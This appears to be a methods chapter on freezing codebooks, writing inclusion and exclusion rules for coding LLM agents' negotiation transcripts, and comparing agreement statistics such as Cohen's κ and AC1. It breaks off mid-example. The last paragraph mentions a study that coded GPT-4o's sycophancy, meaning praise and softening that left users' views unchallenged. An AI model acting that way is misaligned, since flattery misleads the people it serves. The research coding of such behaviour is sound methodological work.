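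Even a fair comparison shows only that a behaviour and an outcome occur together. For example, difficult questions could lead agents both to settle early and to answer wrongly. To find out whether the behaviour causes the outcome, researchers have to change the behaviour and keep everything else the same. Pitre and colleagues ran this kind of test on some features of their system. In one case, giving the agents access to retrieved documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. To test premature consensus in a similar way, researchers would prevent agents from settling early, perhaps by requiring an extra check before they finish, and then count the wrong answers again.

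### Freezing the codebook

Wherever the categories come from, researchers usually revise them as they try them out. They should freeze the codebook's wording before they code any of the transcripts that will supply the results.

If coders change a definition partway through coding, the change can look like a difference in behaviour. Suppose they start with the games under strong conflict and label 40% of rounds as withdrawals. They then decide that the definition is too loose, tighten it, and find 25% in the games without conflict. If the tighter definition would also have given 25% in the first set, the whole difference comes from the codebook, even though the results would seem to show that conflict makes agents withdraw.

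The two sets of instructions in the debate study created the same difficulty. Pitre and colleagues had premature consensus coded twice with nearly identical definitions, and the two runs agreed on 81.2% of debates (κ = 0.62). Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation in a language model's answers, but because the wording also changed slightly, the results don't show how much each contributed.

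Freezing the rules also protects researchers from their own expectations. Someone who hopes to show that withdrawal lowers rewards will come across cases that don't fit, such as an agent that backs down and still earns the maximum. After seeing the reward, they can easily find a good reason to exclude such a case, but if the rule was already fixed, the case stays in the count.

A test of agreement applies only to the version of the scheme that the coders used. Disagreements often lead to better rules, as in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), where disagreement over 536 cases prompted an explicit rule for one category. Coders need to test each new rule too, since a clearer definition may not be easier to apply consistently.

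Researchers set some transcripts aside for development and use only those to revise the codebook. They number each version so readers can tell which one produced the results. Yao and colleagues, for instance, used version 3 of their general instructions and version 6 of a more specialised set for withdrawal, repair and voluntary disclosure. They compared the resulting labels with human ones on 40 rounds they had held back.

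Coders will still find cases that the frozen rules don't cover. They can log these and apply the existing rules as well as they can. If a flaw is too serious to leave, the researchers have to correct the codebook and recode every transcript. This may cost little when the coder is a language model, but that also makes it easy to keep recoding until the results look right. Reporting the results under both versions of the codebook lets readers see how much depended on the change.

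## Inclusion and exclusion rules for withdrawal, repair and partition-setting

Each core label in Yao and colleagues' codebook has a name, a definition, a proposed mechanism, inclusion criteria, exclusion criteria and an example. The three auxiliary tags have all of these except the mechanism. A coder may apply a label only if all its inclusion criteria hold and none of its exclusion criteria does. Withdrawal, repair and partition-setting are close enough that a small change in a conversation can move a round from one category to another.

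### The entry for withdrawal

The category's name in the paper is "coordination withdrawal". The name alone gives a coder little guidance, because people attach different meanings to the same word. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, describe two projects that record protests. One includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while the other excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A coder who knew only the word "protest" would code these events incorrectly for one of the projects.

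An agent counts as withdrawing only if it retreats to a purchase that earns little or nothing when it could have kept pursuing a feasible and more valuable plan. It must retreat because coordination has come to seem risky or because a partner has pushed it to do so with an ultimatum.

The mechanism is the researchers' explanation of the behaviour: the agent escapes uncertainty by leaving the problem instead of solving it. This connects the label to the theory of grounding, but a coder can't check it directly against a transcript. For that, the coder needs the inclusion criteria:

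1. The agent ends up with a clearly cautious result. For example, it asks for too little, avoids valuable resources, takes leftovers or buys something that completes no project.
2. Its motive is fear of a clash or an overdraw, an unpredictable partner, an earlier failure or pressure from the partner.
3. A more valuable plan appears to have been feasible.
4. The purchase reflects the retreat, even if the agent tried to clarify matters earlier in the round.

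The exclusion criteria remove some of the cases that are left. A round is not a withdrawal in any of these situations:

- The agent takes less as part of a feasible split that both agents explicitly agreed to and carried out.
- The agent had no better option, given its projects and budget.
- The agents bargained or worked out a fallback plan, and the result is a negotiated adaptation and not a retreat.
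- The round ended in an overdraw because an agent claimed too much or broke an agreement, and nobody retreated.
- The agent tried to clear up a problem after a failure and did not retreat in the end.

In the entry's example, an agent isn't sure whether its partner will take the same resource, so it gives up its high-value project for a low-value one that can't cause a clash. Both agents could have earned more if they had clarified who would take what.

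Withdrawal is the most common of the five core labels, at 32.6% of rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the final labels for withdrawal, repair and voluntary disclosure, using specialised instructions that Yao and colleagues do not print. The wording above comes from the general instructions they gave to Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the 40 held-back rounds, Gemini with the general instructions found withdrawal in 20%, while Opus with the specialised ones found it in 47.5%. Since both the model and the instructions changed, we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the rules.

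Dividing an entry into separate parts seems to help when the coder is a language model. Halterman and Keith rewrote three published codebooks in a similar layout and had small models apply them. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the coder finds most of the true cases with few false positives. With the new layout, F1 for one model, Mistral-7B, rose from 0.51 to 0.65 on protests in the United States and from 0.44 to 0.53 on political violence in Pakistan. On party manifestos, which had 142 categories, it barely changed from 0.14.

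### The entries for repair and partition-setting

Repair, or "misalignment recovery", has three inclusion criteria:

1. At least one agent detects a misunderstanding, an uncertainty, a potential conflict or an earlier failure.
2. An agent acts on the problem by asking for clarification, sharing private details that help, correcting a false belief or suggesting a new plan.
3. The exchange improves their shared understanding or produces a revised plan that both understand.

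Coders do not apply the label to routine planning in which no problem has come up, or to an agent that notices a problem and withdraws without clarifying it. The label can apply even if the resulting plan isn't the best one available.

In the example from the transcripts, agent B proposes a plan based on a mistake about A's project. A points out that the project needs 1 gold and 6 wood, and suggests that B take 3 gold and 3 stone while A takes 3 gold and 9 wood. B accepts, both buy what they agreed, and the pair earns the best joint reward. Repair was coded in 685 rounds, or 23.8%.

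Partition-setting, or "domain specialization", has four inclusion criteria:

1. The agents settle on roles, resources, projects or areas that do not overlap.
2. Both publicly accept this division in the current round, or both explicitly continue one that they followed in earlier rounds.
3. Both acknowledge the division or visibly act on it, and the public conversation makes clear that they share it.
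4. Their purchases stay within the division and reduce competition for the resources.

Seven exclusion criteria follow. The label does not cover:

- a proposal that the partner never accepts, unless it continues an established pattern
- a single split by numbers that does not give each agent its own area
- purchases that merely happen not to overlap
- ordinary bargaining over quantities of the same resource
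- a claim to an area that the partner ignores
- purchases that overlap in a way that violates the division
- clearing up a confusion without establishing lasting roles or areas

Yao and colleagues found partition-setting in 742 rounds (25.8%). In their example from the transcripts, A says it will focus on glass and probably take all 10. B plans to buy about 5 ruby and asks whether A would be content with the remaining 1. A then buys 10 glass, and B buys all 6 ruby.

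This example is slightly awkward because the rules require both agents to accept the division or continue an old one, but the printed lines contain no reply from A to B's question. The excerpt comes from the last round of a game, so the agents may have set up the division earlier. A coder who learned the category from these lines alone could conclude that two announcements and a lucky result are enough.

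### What exclusion rules do

Many exclusion rules keep out cases that only resemble the behaviour being coded. Two agents who agree that one gets 6 stone and the other gets 4 have divided a quantity, but they still share the resource and may have to bargain again next round, so the rule against quantity bargaining excludes this case from partition-setting. Researchers who study human talk face the same problem. *Other-initiated repair in English* (Kendrick, 2015) found that in a substantial proportion of possible repairs in recorded conversation, speakers were using the forms of repair to do something else.

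Other exclusion rules send a case to a different category:

| What happens | Label a coder might expect | Label under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| An agent notices a problem, then retreats | Repair | Withdrawal |
| The agents clear up a confusion but set no lasting roles | Partition-setting | Repair |
| The agents find that they understood the task differently and agree on a new plan | Misaligned mental models | Repair |
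| An agent departs from a promise that the two understood differently | Broken agreement | Misaligned mental models, or repair if they resolve it |

Rules that separate two codes are clearest when both entries contain them. In the codebook on violence in Pakistan, the entry for riots assigns clashes between a crowd and the police to "violent political demonstration", and the entry for demonstrations assigns clashes between two non-state groups to "riot". The entries for withdrawal and repair also refer to each other. But the entry for repair doesn't mention partition-setting, so a round in which agents correct a mistake and then divide the resources can receive both labels.

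The remaining exclusions stop coders from inferring behaviour from the result, which they can see. If A buys only gold and B buys only stone, coders need evidence of an accepted division before they code partition-setting. If a round ends in an overdraw, they code withdrawal only if an agent actually retreated beforehand.

Exclusions alone can't define a category. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) had a language model apply the Pakistani codebook to news reports and traced some of its mistakes to the rules. The entry for "Other" mainly told coders to use it for events that fit nowhere else. Of the reports that human coders had put there, the model labelled only 42% as "Other" and 30% as assassinations. This was partly due to a gap in the entry for assassination. The definition required deliberate targeting, but a later clarification covered any body found with bullet wounds or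 signs of torture, without repeating that condition.

Tai and Li gave "Other" two positive conditions: the report gives too little information about the perpetrator and the target, or the event fits none of the named categories. They also added the missing condition to "Assassination". On reports they had not used to find the faults, F1 rose from 0.429 to 0.535 for "Other" and from 0.725 to 0.771 for riots, although they had not changed the riots entry. Cases that belong in one category can be wrongly assigned to another whose definition is vague, so repairing one entry can improve the labels in another. Tai and Li note that a higher F1 means only that the model reproduces the human labels better and does not prove that the new rules fit the concept.

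### A long list of exclusions

The tag for "voluntary project disclosure" has the longest exclusion list in the negotiation codebook. It covers agents who publicly reveal concrete details of their private projects without being asked. A statement that a project requires 3 silicon and 2 fiber counts, as does a statement that an agent can't complete anything with fewer than 2 silicon. The list rules out many statements that come close:

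- "I plan to buy 5 silicon" gives an intention, but no detail of the project.
- "project_b uses pixie_dust" names a resource without a quantity.
- "2 gold should let me run project_a" contains a quantity, but does not state what the project requires.
- An answer to a direct question about the same detail isn't voluntary.
- A repeated detail counts only the first time, unless the projects have changed.

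This much guidance leaves a coder less to decide in each case, but some of the rules affect what the counts mean. For example, two agents who reveal everything at the first opportunity can receive the tag only in round 1 of a four-round game with fixed projects, or 25% of rounds. If the projects change every round, they receive it in all four. Comparing the two conditions under these rules would show a difference in disclosure even if the agents were equally open.

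The rule on repeats fits badly with another condition of the experiment, in which one agent loses its memory after each round. Its partner then has good reason to explain its projects again. The information is new to the listener, but the printed rule excludes it because someone has already disclosed it in the same game.

In the final coding, Opus used its specialised instructions and tagged disclosure in 55.7% of rounds. *Who Writes the Codebook?* (2026), which has a language model draft entries with similar fields, includes an instruction that treats "a code so broad it would absorb most units" as a defect. That is too strict as a general rule, since some behaviour is common. But the disclosure tag also does little to separate good rounds from bad ones. It appears in 53.0% of rounds with the best joint reward, 59.8% of rounds that fell short of it without an overdraw, and 56.8% of overdrawn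 rounds.

A long list of rules helps only if the coder follows it. To test this, Halterman and Keith added a rule to a codebook entry so that the category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and added a sentence about elephants to the document. Researchers can try all four combinations of the two additions, and a coder who follows the codebook should drop the label only when both are present. The two small models in the study did poorly. One also suggested the label for support of the welfare state for a passage about education funding, although that entry explicitly excludes education.

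These models came out in 2023 and 2024, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. The test is still useful because it takes little effort and has a known right answer. For the negotiation game, a researcher could add a rule that withdrawal doesn't apply if an agent mentions the weather, then insert a remark about rain into a clear case of withdrawal.

### One exchange with three endings

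In an invented round, agent A can earn 12 points with 6 stone or 8 points with 6 gold, but can't complete both projects. Agent B needs 4 stone and 6 wood to earn 10 points. The pool holds 10 stone, so both agents can complete their best projects, for a total of 22 points.

A asks what B plans to buy, and B answers that it will probably want some stone. A then sends one of the three messages below. In each case, B replies "OK, 4 stone is enough for me" and buys 4 stone and 6 wood.

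| A's message | A's purchase | Joint reward | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I wanted 6 stone, but I'd rather not risk a clash." | 6 gold | 18 | Withdrawal |
| "We might clash, because I need 6 of the 10. How many do you need?" | 6 stone | 22 | Repair |
| "Then you take the stone, and I'll take the gold." | 6 gold | 18 | Partition-setting |

After the first message, A earns 8 points when it could have earned 12. It has stated its fear of a clash, and it buys gold even though B's reply leaves 6 stone free. The round meets all four criteria for withdrawal. B's reply supplies the missing information, but the round is still coded as withdrawal rather than repair under the rule for agents who notice a problem and retreat. It isn't partition-setting because nobody proposed a division and the purchases only happened not to overlap.

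With the second message, A notices the same problem and asks about it. B's answer shows there is enough stone for both, so the exchange meets the criteria for repair. The agents have split the stone by quantity and neither has an area of its own, so the rule against quantity bargaining excludes partition-setting.

The third message proposes a division by resource. B's "OK" accepts it, and both purchases stay within it. Nobody has pointed to a problem, so this is routine planning rather than repair. If A's private reasoning showed that it proposed the division because it feared a clash, the exchange would meet all the inclusion criteria for withdrawal, but the rule on agreed splits would still exclude that label.

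The first and third versions end with identical purchases and the same loss of 4 points. Yao and colleagues mark withdrawal as negative and partition-setting as positive, so the two versions would get opposite marks. This makes sense if the labels describe how agents coordinate, because only the third pair has an arrangement it can reuse. But the positive mark does not mean the pair found a good plan.

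Political scientists use similar rules to sort news reports. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, give the example of an activist's hunger strike. Under their scheme, announcing the strike is a threat, carrying it out is a protest, and ending it after negotiations is a concession. The words "hunger strike" appear in all three reports, so a coder who matches words to category names would probably get two of them wrong.

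He and colleagues tested how much such rules help four small language models. With category names alone, the average F1 was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and a fuller codebook with examples and rules for neighbouring categories raised it to 0.633. They added the examples and the rules together, so the study doesn't show which helped more. Reversing the order of the entries in the fuller codebook changed 21.2% of the labels, so the models did not rely only on the rules.

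The three invented messages can also serve as training examples. A typical withdrawal shows coders what the category is about, but they learn where it ends from cases that barely miss it. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), a study of tutoring conversations, includes such cases in its codebook revision by having a language model write plausible statements that meet most of a category's criteria but fail one. Each entry in the negotiation codebook has one full example of what counts, and would be easier to apply with a near miss beside it.

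### Is an even split a withdrawal?

Yao and colleagues illustrate withdrawal with a round that seems to break their own rules. A proposes to take 6 stone and leave 4 for B. B wants the 6 instead, because it could then run one of its projects twice and earn 18 points. A suggests 5 each as a middle ground, and B agrees.

In the note, the coder describes this as a retreat to a safe compromise that avoided an overdraw but left value unrealised. That is a fair criticism of the plan, since B's figures imply that each run needs 3 stone, so with 5 it can run the project only once. But the first exclusion criterion covers explicit, feasible splits that both agents carry out, so the round isn't a withdrawal under the printed rules unless one of them bought something else, which the excerpt doesn't show. The motive is also missing from the printed messages, since neither agent mentions a clash or an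 earlier failure. The specialised instructions may treat compromises differently, which would explain the mismatch, but a reader can't tell from the printed entry alone.

Coders given conflicting guidance have to choose which part to follow. Tai and Li found such a conflict in a codebook for statements about European summits. One passage classed statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as purely descriptive. Another allowed politicians to claim or share credit for future actions, so a statement crediting a particular government with a future action fitted both.

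Tai and Li narrowed the descriptive category so that such a statement belongs in it only if it credits no specific actor. On new statements, F1 for sharing credit rose from 0.589 to 0.653, while F1 for descriptive statements fell slightly, from 0.623 to 0.605.

Moving the border of withdrawal would also involve a trade-off. If every agreed split is exempt, coders can rely on evidence that is easy to check: an offer, an acceptance and two matching purchases. But the category then leaves out pairs who settle too soon, which may be one of the most common ways to lose reward while staying polite. The exemption also creates a loophole. If A offers to leave all the stone to B out of fear, and B replies "fine by me", the exchange counts as an agreed split even though A clearly retreated.

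If hasty compromises count, the category covers more of the lost reward, but coders have to decide how much discussion is enough. According to the note on the 5/5 split, the agents had not "fully" compared the better plans. One coder might accept a single question about the other agent's projects, while another might expect the agents to work out every option. The third exclusion criterion offers little help because it separates a "negotiated adaptation" from a "retreat" but gives no test for telling them apart.

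Exempting even splits from the withdrawal label could noticeably lower the withdrawal rate. Requests for a shared resource were equal in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds fell short of the best result. That is 6.1% of all rounds, or about 176. If all of these were among the 940 withdrawals, removing them would lower the rate from 32.6% to about 26.5%. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of these rounds may never have had the label. Exempting uneven compromises as well would lower the rate further.

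A coding scheme could give compromises that the agents never examined their own category, so that coders don't have to count them as withdrawal. Coders could identify these compromises by something visible in the conversation, such as the agents accepting a split before either has stated what its projects need. Researchers could then report the rates of withdrawal and unexamined compromise separately or add them together.

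### When the definition contains the result

Partition-setting appears in only 1.6% of overdrawn rounds, largely because of how it is defined. If the agents agree to divide stone and gold, and one of them then buys the other's stone, the round loses the label. A round with the label can therefore end in an overdraw only if the agents clash over something they didn't divide, such as wood, or if the coder has made a mistake.

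Suppose agents agree on a partition in 100 rounds and keep to it in 80. None of those 80 rounds ends in an overdraw, but 15 of the other 20 do. Under the present rule, a study would report 80 cases of partition-setting and no overdraws. A developer deciding whether to have agents propose partitions would need to know that 15 of the 100 rounds ended in an overdraw, because nobody knows beforehand which agreements will hold.

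The rule counts a partition only if both agents keep it. Talk in the game is not binding, so counting every agreement would treat empty promises as coordination. A partition that both agents keep is also closer to what people mean by a division of labour. However, this rule means the label can't be used to show that partitions prevent overdraws.

The comparison is fairer without the overdrawn rounds. Partition-setting appears in 43.9% of rounds with the best joint reward, compared with 7.9% of rounds that fell short without an overdraw. The supply was sufficient in both groups, and the definition does not require a high reward, so the rule on purchases can't explain most of this gap. However, the coder saw how much the agents had earned and may have been more likely to recognise a partition in a successful round.

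Repair is less closely tied to the result. The definition does not require agents to settle on the best plan, so the label can appear in rounds that earned little. Repair occurs in 25.7% of rounds that fell short without an overdraw and 29.5% of rounds with the best joint reward. This suggests that agents often correct a misunderstanding and still settle on a poor plan, which would have been impossible to detect if the definition had required a good result.

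The definition does require the repair itself to succeed. Yao and colleagues explain that repair is rare in overdrawn rounds (0.9%) because the partner must visibly take up the correction. If A corrects B's mistake and B ignores the correction, the round isn't labelled as repair. The scheme therefore can't show how often attempts at repair fail, which a developer would want to know before training agents to ask more questions.

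Research on human conversation separates the form of a repair from its outcome. In an example from Dingemanse, Blythe and Dirksmeyer (2014), *Formats for other-initiation of repair across languages*, a listener asks "who?" and the speaker answers "Sibbie's sister". The listener's reaction, "Oh really?", is not part of the three-turn sequence of problem, question and answer. A related scheme by Dingemanse, Kendrick and Enfield (2016), *A Coding Scheme for Other-initiated Repair Across Languages*, was developed and tested in a project on 12 languages. A coder who identifies repair by the three-turn sequence has less to infer, but would also count a question and answer that left both agents as confused as before.

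Whether a retreat counts as withdrawal depends partly on the result, because the entry requires that a better plan was feasible. It doesn't specify for whom the plan must be better. The coder marked withdrawal in 11.9% of the rounds with the best joint reward. No plan could have earned those pairs more in total, so either the coder was wrong or the better plan was better only for the agent that retreated. When the agents' interests conflict, the best joint plan may require one of them to give way, so the same concession could be a failure for that agent and a success for the pair.

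Yao and colleagues, by contrast, leave the result out of their tag for appeals to fairness. The coder marks only whether an agent uses fairness to justify a plan, and is told not to judge whether the appeal was sincere or the plan was good. The researchers can then compare the tag with purchases and rewards. The same approach could work for partition-setting. Coders could mark the agreement from the messages alone, and a program could check whether the purchases followed it.

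## Measuring agreement between coders

Two coders will sometimes apply a codebook differently, however carefully it is worded. Suppose two people independently read the same 200 rounds of the negotiation game and decide, for each round, whether an agent withdrew and whether an agent made a threat. In this invented example, withdrawal is about as common as Yao and colleagues found, and threats are rare.

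| | Withdrawal | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say yes | 50 | 2 |
| Only coder A says yes | 15 | 3 |
| Only coder B says yes | 15 | 3 |
| Both coders say no | 120 | 192 |

The coders gave the same answer more often about threats (194 rounds) than about withdrawal (170 rounds). But in 192 of those 194 rounds, neither coder saw a threat. At least one of them saw a threat in eight rounds, and both did in only two. Researchers could therefore describe agreement on threats as nearly perfect or as weak, depending on the measure they use.

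### Percent agreement and Cohen's κ

Percent agreement, written p_o for "observed", is the share of rounds in which the coders' answers match. It is 170/200 = 0.85 for withdrawal and 194/200 = 0.97 for threats.

Some of these matches would occur by chance even if the coders ignored the transcripts. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed κ in 1960 to correct for this. His estimate of chance agreement, p_e, assumes that each coder says yes at their own rate, regardless of which round they are coding.

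Both coders say yes to withdrawal in 65 of 200 rounds, or 32.5%. By chance, they would both say yes in 0.325 × 0.325 = 10.6% of rounds and both say no in 0.675 × 0.675 = 45.6%, so p_e is 0.561. They could have beaten chance by at most 1 − 0.561 = 0.439, and they did beat it by 0.85 − 0.561 = 0.289. Kappa is the second number divided by the first:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.289 / 0.439 = 0.66

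*Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of a handbook by the statistician Kilem Gwet, quotes Cohen's description of the result as "the proportion of agreement after chance agreement is removed from consideration".

For threats, each coder said yes in 2.5% of rounds, so p_e is 0.025² + 0.975² = 0.95125. The coders' actual agreement exceeded this by 0.01875 out of a possible 0.04875, so κ is 0.38. They disagreed in 3% of rounds, while coders saying yes at random at the same rate would have disagreed in 4.9%. On withdrawal, they disagreed in 15% of rounds, compared with 43.9% at random. Kappa is 1 minus the observed rate of disagreement divided by the rate expected by chance, so it falls below 0 if coders disagree more often than they would by chance.

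The handbook chapter objects that multiplying the two coders' rates gives a probability of agreement only if they answer independently, and coders who read the same transcript with the same codebook don't. This is a fair warning against reading p_e as the share of rounds in which the coders guessed, a share nobody can observe. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) points out that every chance term follows from a model of how coders would answer if they had nothing to agree about. The alternatives to Cohen's κ use other models.

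### Fleiss' κ, Krippendorff's α, PABAK and AC1

Joseph Fleiss published a measure for more than two coders in 1971. For each round, it takes the share of coder pairs that gave the same answer. If two of three coders see a threat, only one of the three pairs agrees, and the round scores 0.33. The average over all rounds is p_o. To get p_e, Fleiss pooled all the coders' answers into a single rate of yes answers, π, and calculated π² + (1 − π)².

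Fleiss also called this measure kappa, but with two coders it gives Scott's π, an older coefficient, rather than Cohen's κ (Klein, 2018, *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*). The two coefficients differ when coders use a label at different rates. In the handbook chapter's example, one rater puts 55 of 100 people in a category, the other puts 40 in it, and they agree on 75 of the 100. Cohen's κ is 0.51 and Scott's π is 0.50. Fleiss' measure uses only the number of coders who chose each answer, so different people can code different rounds.

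Krippendorff's α starts from disagreement. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement that would result from drawing answers at random from the pool of all answers. For two coders and a yes/no label, the formula is

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n_yes × n_no)

where n is the number of single answers, d is the number of units on which the coders disagree, and n_yes and n_no count each kind of answer. In Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, two observers judge ten items and agree on six. Their 20 answers contain 6 of one kind and 14 of the other, so α is 1 − 19 × 4 / (6 × 14) = 0.095, which is barely better than chance. Alpha can also give credit for near misses on a scale. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers use the numbers 1 to 5. Alpha is 0.743 if every disagreement counts the same, and 0.815 if the numbers are ranks and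 a 2 against a 3 counts as a small error.

PABAK, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, sets p_e at 0.5 for every yes/no label. The formula then simplifies to 2p_o − 1, so PABAK is just percent agreement on a different scale. With q categories, the same idea gives a p_e of 1/q. According to the handbook chapter, several groups invented this coefficient independently between 1945 and 1981. Some critics object that researchers could raise it by adding categories nobody uses. The chapter dismisses this as malpractice by the researcher, which no statistic can fix. But a scheme may have many rarely used categories for legitimate reasons, and these raise the coefficient too.

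Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced AC1 with a different account of chance:

1. A coder who is sure about a unit gives the correct answer, and a coder who is unsure tosses a coin.
2. If at least one of two coders tosses a coin, they agree half the time. Chance agreement is therefore half the share of units on which somebody guesses.
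3. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it from how often coders use the label. Coders who always guessed would say yes half the time. The estimate is 4π(1 − π), which is 1 when π is one half and falls towards 0 as a label becomes very rare or very common.
4. Half of this gives p_e = 2π(1 − π).

For threats, p_e is 2 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.049. Under AC1, the rarity of threats therefore implies that the coders hardly ever guessed.

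| Measure | Chance agreement on a yes/no label | Assumption about chance | Coders | Missing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's κ | ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the coders' rates of yes | Each coder answers at random at their own rate | Two | Researchers usually drop units that only one coder labelled |
| Fleiss' κ | π² + (1 − π)² | All coders answer at random at one shared rate | Two or more | The basic formula needs the same number of labels on every unit |
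| Krippendorff's α | As for Fleiss, with a small-sample correction | Answers come at random from the pool of all answers | Two or more | Uses every unit with at least two labels |
| PABAK | 0.5 | Coders choose yes and no equally often | Two, or more by averaging pairs | As for Cohen's κ |
| AC1 | 2π(1 − π) | Unsure coders toss a coin, and a very rare or common label means little guessing | Two or more | The basic formula needs the same number of labels on every unit |

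Gwet later extended all of these measures to incomplete data. Klein explains that in this framework a unit with a single label still helps to estimate how common the label is, but only units with two or more labels count towards observed agreement. Klein cites evidence that this causes less bias than deleting incomplete units when labels are missing completely at random, but knew of no studies of labels missing in other ways. Coders may well skip the rounds they find hardest, which would make agreement look higher than it is. Menzner and Leidner warn against storing a missing answer as a "no", since the coder never made that decision.

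### Why the measures part ways

The measures give similar results for withdrawal and very different ones for threats.

| Measure | Withdrawal | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 85% | 97% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Fleiss' κ | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| PABAK | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| AC1 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Positive agreement | 0.77 | 0.40 |

Cohen's κ and Fleiss' κ match because the two invented coders say yes equally often, and α differs only by its small-sample correction. The other coefficients differ because chance agreement (p_e) is calculated differently in each. For threats, p_e is 0.951 in κ, 0.5 in PABAK and 0.049 in AC1. The coders disagree on 3% of rounds, which is most of the 4.9% disagreement expected by chance under κ but a small part of the 50% under PABAK and the 95.1% under AC1.

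The bottom row shows positive agreement, which leaves out the rounds in which both coders said no. It is twice the number of rounds where both said yes, divided by the total number of yes answers from both coders. For threats, this is 2 × 2 / (5 + 5) = 0.40, so if one coder reports a threat, there is a 40% chance that the other reports it too.

When both coders use a label equally often, as here, κ is positive agreement corrected for chance. Random answers would produce a positive agreement equal to the label's prevalence. Correcting for this gives (0.40 − 0.025) / (1 − 0.025) = 0.38 for threats and (0.77 − 0.325) / (1 − 0.325) = 0.66 for withdrawal, which are the two kappas. The correction is small for a rare label, so κ is close to positive agreement, and the 192 rounds without a threat hardly affect it.

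### Is κ unfair to rare labels?

Gwet considers it a defect of κ that it can be low when agreement is high. In an example from Gwet's 2008 paper, two raters sort 125 people into a plus and a minus category. Both raters put 118 people in the plus category, and they disagree about the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of people, but Scott's π is −0.03. Gwet finds this counterintuitive and expects such raters to be highly reliable. Gwet's AC1 for the same data is 0.94.

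The example can support the opposing view equally well. One rater put two people in the minus category and the other put five there, but they never chose the same person. A clinic could not rely on these ratings to learn who belongs in that category.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, also found that κ becomes deceptively low once prevalence passes about 60%, while AC1 stays close to percent agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports both measures for four pairs of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder. Kappa was 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and AC1 was 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. The paper recommends AC1 because it is closer to the pairs' percent agreement, which ranged from 88% to 100%. This is a weak reason, since both measures are meant to correct percent agreement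 for chance. The two measures also rank the middle pairs in opposite order, so AC1 is not simply κ with higher values. For the same reason, the verbal grades that researchers attach to κ don't carry over to AC1, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions.

A better argument from critics of κ is that equally skilled coders get different scores depending on how common the behaviour is. If two coders each answer wrongly in a random 10% of rounds, they agree on 82% of rounds whatever the prevalence, but κ is 0.64 when half the rounds contain the behaviour and 0.15 when 2.5% do. This is unfair if κ is supposed to measure skill.

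The labels, however, are much worse in the second case. In 200 rounds with five real threats, such a coder would on average find 4.5 of them and report 19.5 threats that aren't there, so about four in five threat labels would be wrong. With 100 real cases in 200 rounds, only one label in ten would be wrong. The lower κ reflects worse data, even though the coder is just as careful. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* makes the related point that in medical studies, under certain conditions, κ indicates how much coding errors weaken a measured association, and that this also depends on prevalence.

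Gwet supports AC1 with a simulation. At a prevalence of 95%, with raters who guess 5% of the time, κ was 32% to 39% below the true reliability and AC1 was less than 1% below it. But the simulated raters choose either category with equal probability when unsure and are otherwise always right, which is what AC1 assumes. A real coder who isn't sure whether a remark is a threat will probably say no, particularly if the codebook requires every criterion to hold, and AC1 would then count that answer as certain.

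Comparing the threat coders with two kinds of bad coding shows how much this matters.

| Measure | The two coders | Both guess, saying yes 2.5% of the time | Coder A as before, coder B never says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 97.0% | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| PABAK | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| AC1 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| κ | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive agreement | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0 |

If coder B never reported a threat, percent agreement and PABAK would rise and AC1 would stay the same. Menzner and Leidner found the same weakness in simulations. When coders ignored the material and said yes 20% of the time, AC1 averaged 0.53 and PABAK 0.36, while a κ based on pooled rates was close to 0. They don't consider this a failure of AC1 or PABAK, because zero means something different for each measure. They also cite Werner Vach and Oke Gerke, who argued in 2023 that AC1 measures something different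 from κ, so replacing κ with AC1 doesn't fix κ's problems.

κ and positive agreement are more useful than AC1 for a study meant to count or compare threats. A high AC1 would be more relevant if the main purpose were to confirm that threats are absent. Menzner and Leidner give a similar case, in which an aircraft inspector correctly leaves most boxes for defects unticked.

A low κ can mean that the coders are poor or that the sample contained too few cases to test them. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, two annotators checked samples from each stage of the analysis. They judged most items correct, and κ was 0.000 in some subsets where one annotator gave the same answer every time. The study attributes this to prevalence and concludes from AC1 and percent agreement that reliability was strong. A more cautious conclusion is that those subsets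 didn't test whether that annotator would notice an incorrect item. If both coders give the same single answer to every item, κ is undefined, as *ragR* (2026) notes, while AC1 is a perfect 1.

Readers can calculate positive agreement even when a study doesn't report it. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to a question labelled "Complete" in 11.8% of cases, with a κ of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. These figures imply about 88% raw agreement and a positive agreement of about 0.48, which means that when one annotator said yes, another also said yes about half the time.

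### One conversation that decides κ

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with a very common label in *The AI's Poker Face*. They had people talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism and studied whether the model changed their opinions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, coded the 452 conversations. One of the labels was sycophancy, meaning that GPT-4o protected rapport with so much praise and softening that the user's position went unchallenged. To check the coding, the primary researcher labelled 19 conversations that had not been used to refine the instructions.

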